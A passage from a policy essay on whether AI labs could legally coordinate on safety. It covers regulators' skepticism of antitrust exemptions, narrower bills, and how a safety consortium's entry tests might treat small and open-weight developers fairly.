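Regulators have been much less receptive to an antitrust exemption. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that rivals be allowed to slow down together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

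A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect labs that share information about threats, as Mills (2026) describes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing information wouldn't protect labs that agreed to slow down together.

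In November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, including prompt answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks existing law leaves the labs more room than the debate suggests. A consortium could therefore submit its testing rules to the agencies before adopting them. This would take time, and a favourable answer wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

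### Do entry tests protect incumbents?

Ferguson's suspicion about laws also applies to consortia, because established companies can write a test that they already pass and that their challengers can't afford. A $5 million outside evaluation would take 0.05 percent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 10 percent at one with revenue of $50 million. A consortium could reduce this problem by charging members in proportion to revenue and paying for the tests from a common fund.

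Developers of open models also object that a test requiring monitoring or recall would exclude their models, however carefully built. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a developer can do neither once it has published the model's weights.

If someone finds a dangerous ability in an open model after release, nobody can withdraw every copy, and a safety consortium has good reason to care about that. But it could require something open developers are able to show, such as evidence that outsiders can't easily remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It could also apply this requirement only to models with dangerous abilities, so that makers of weak open models could join easily. An open developer that failed the requirement would then be excluded because of a risk, not because of how it distributes its models.

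Whether outsiders believe this will depend on who sets the test and judges the results. Valentine notes that fair procedures, with hearings and written reasons, help show that a group is acting in good faith. They also leave a record that a rejected company can challenge. Rejection does limited harm while a company can sell its models without the label. If governments or large customers start to require the label, rejection would do much more harm, and the consortium would need independent judges far more than it does today.
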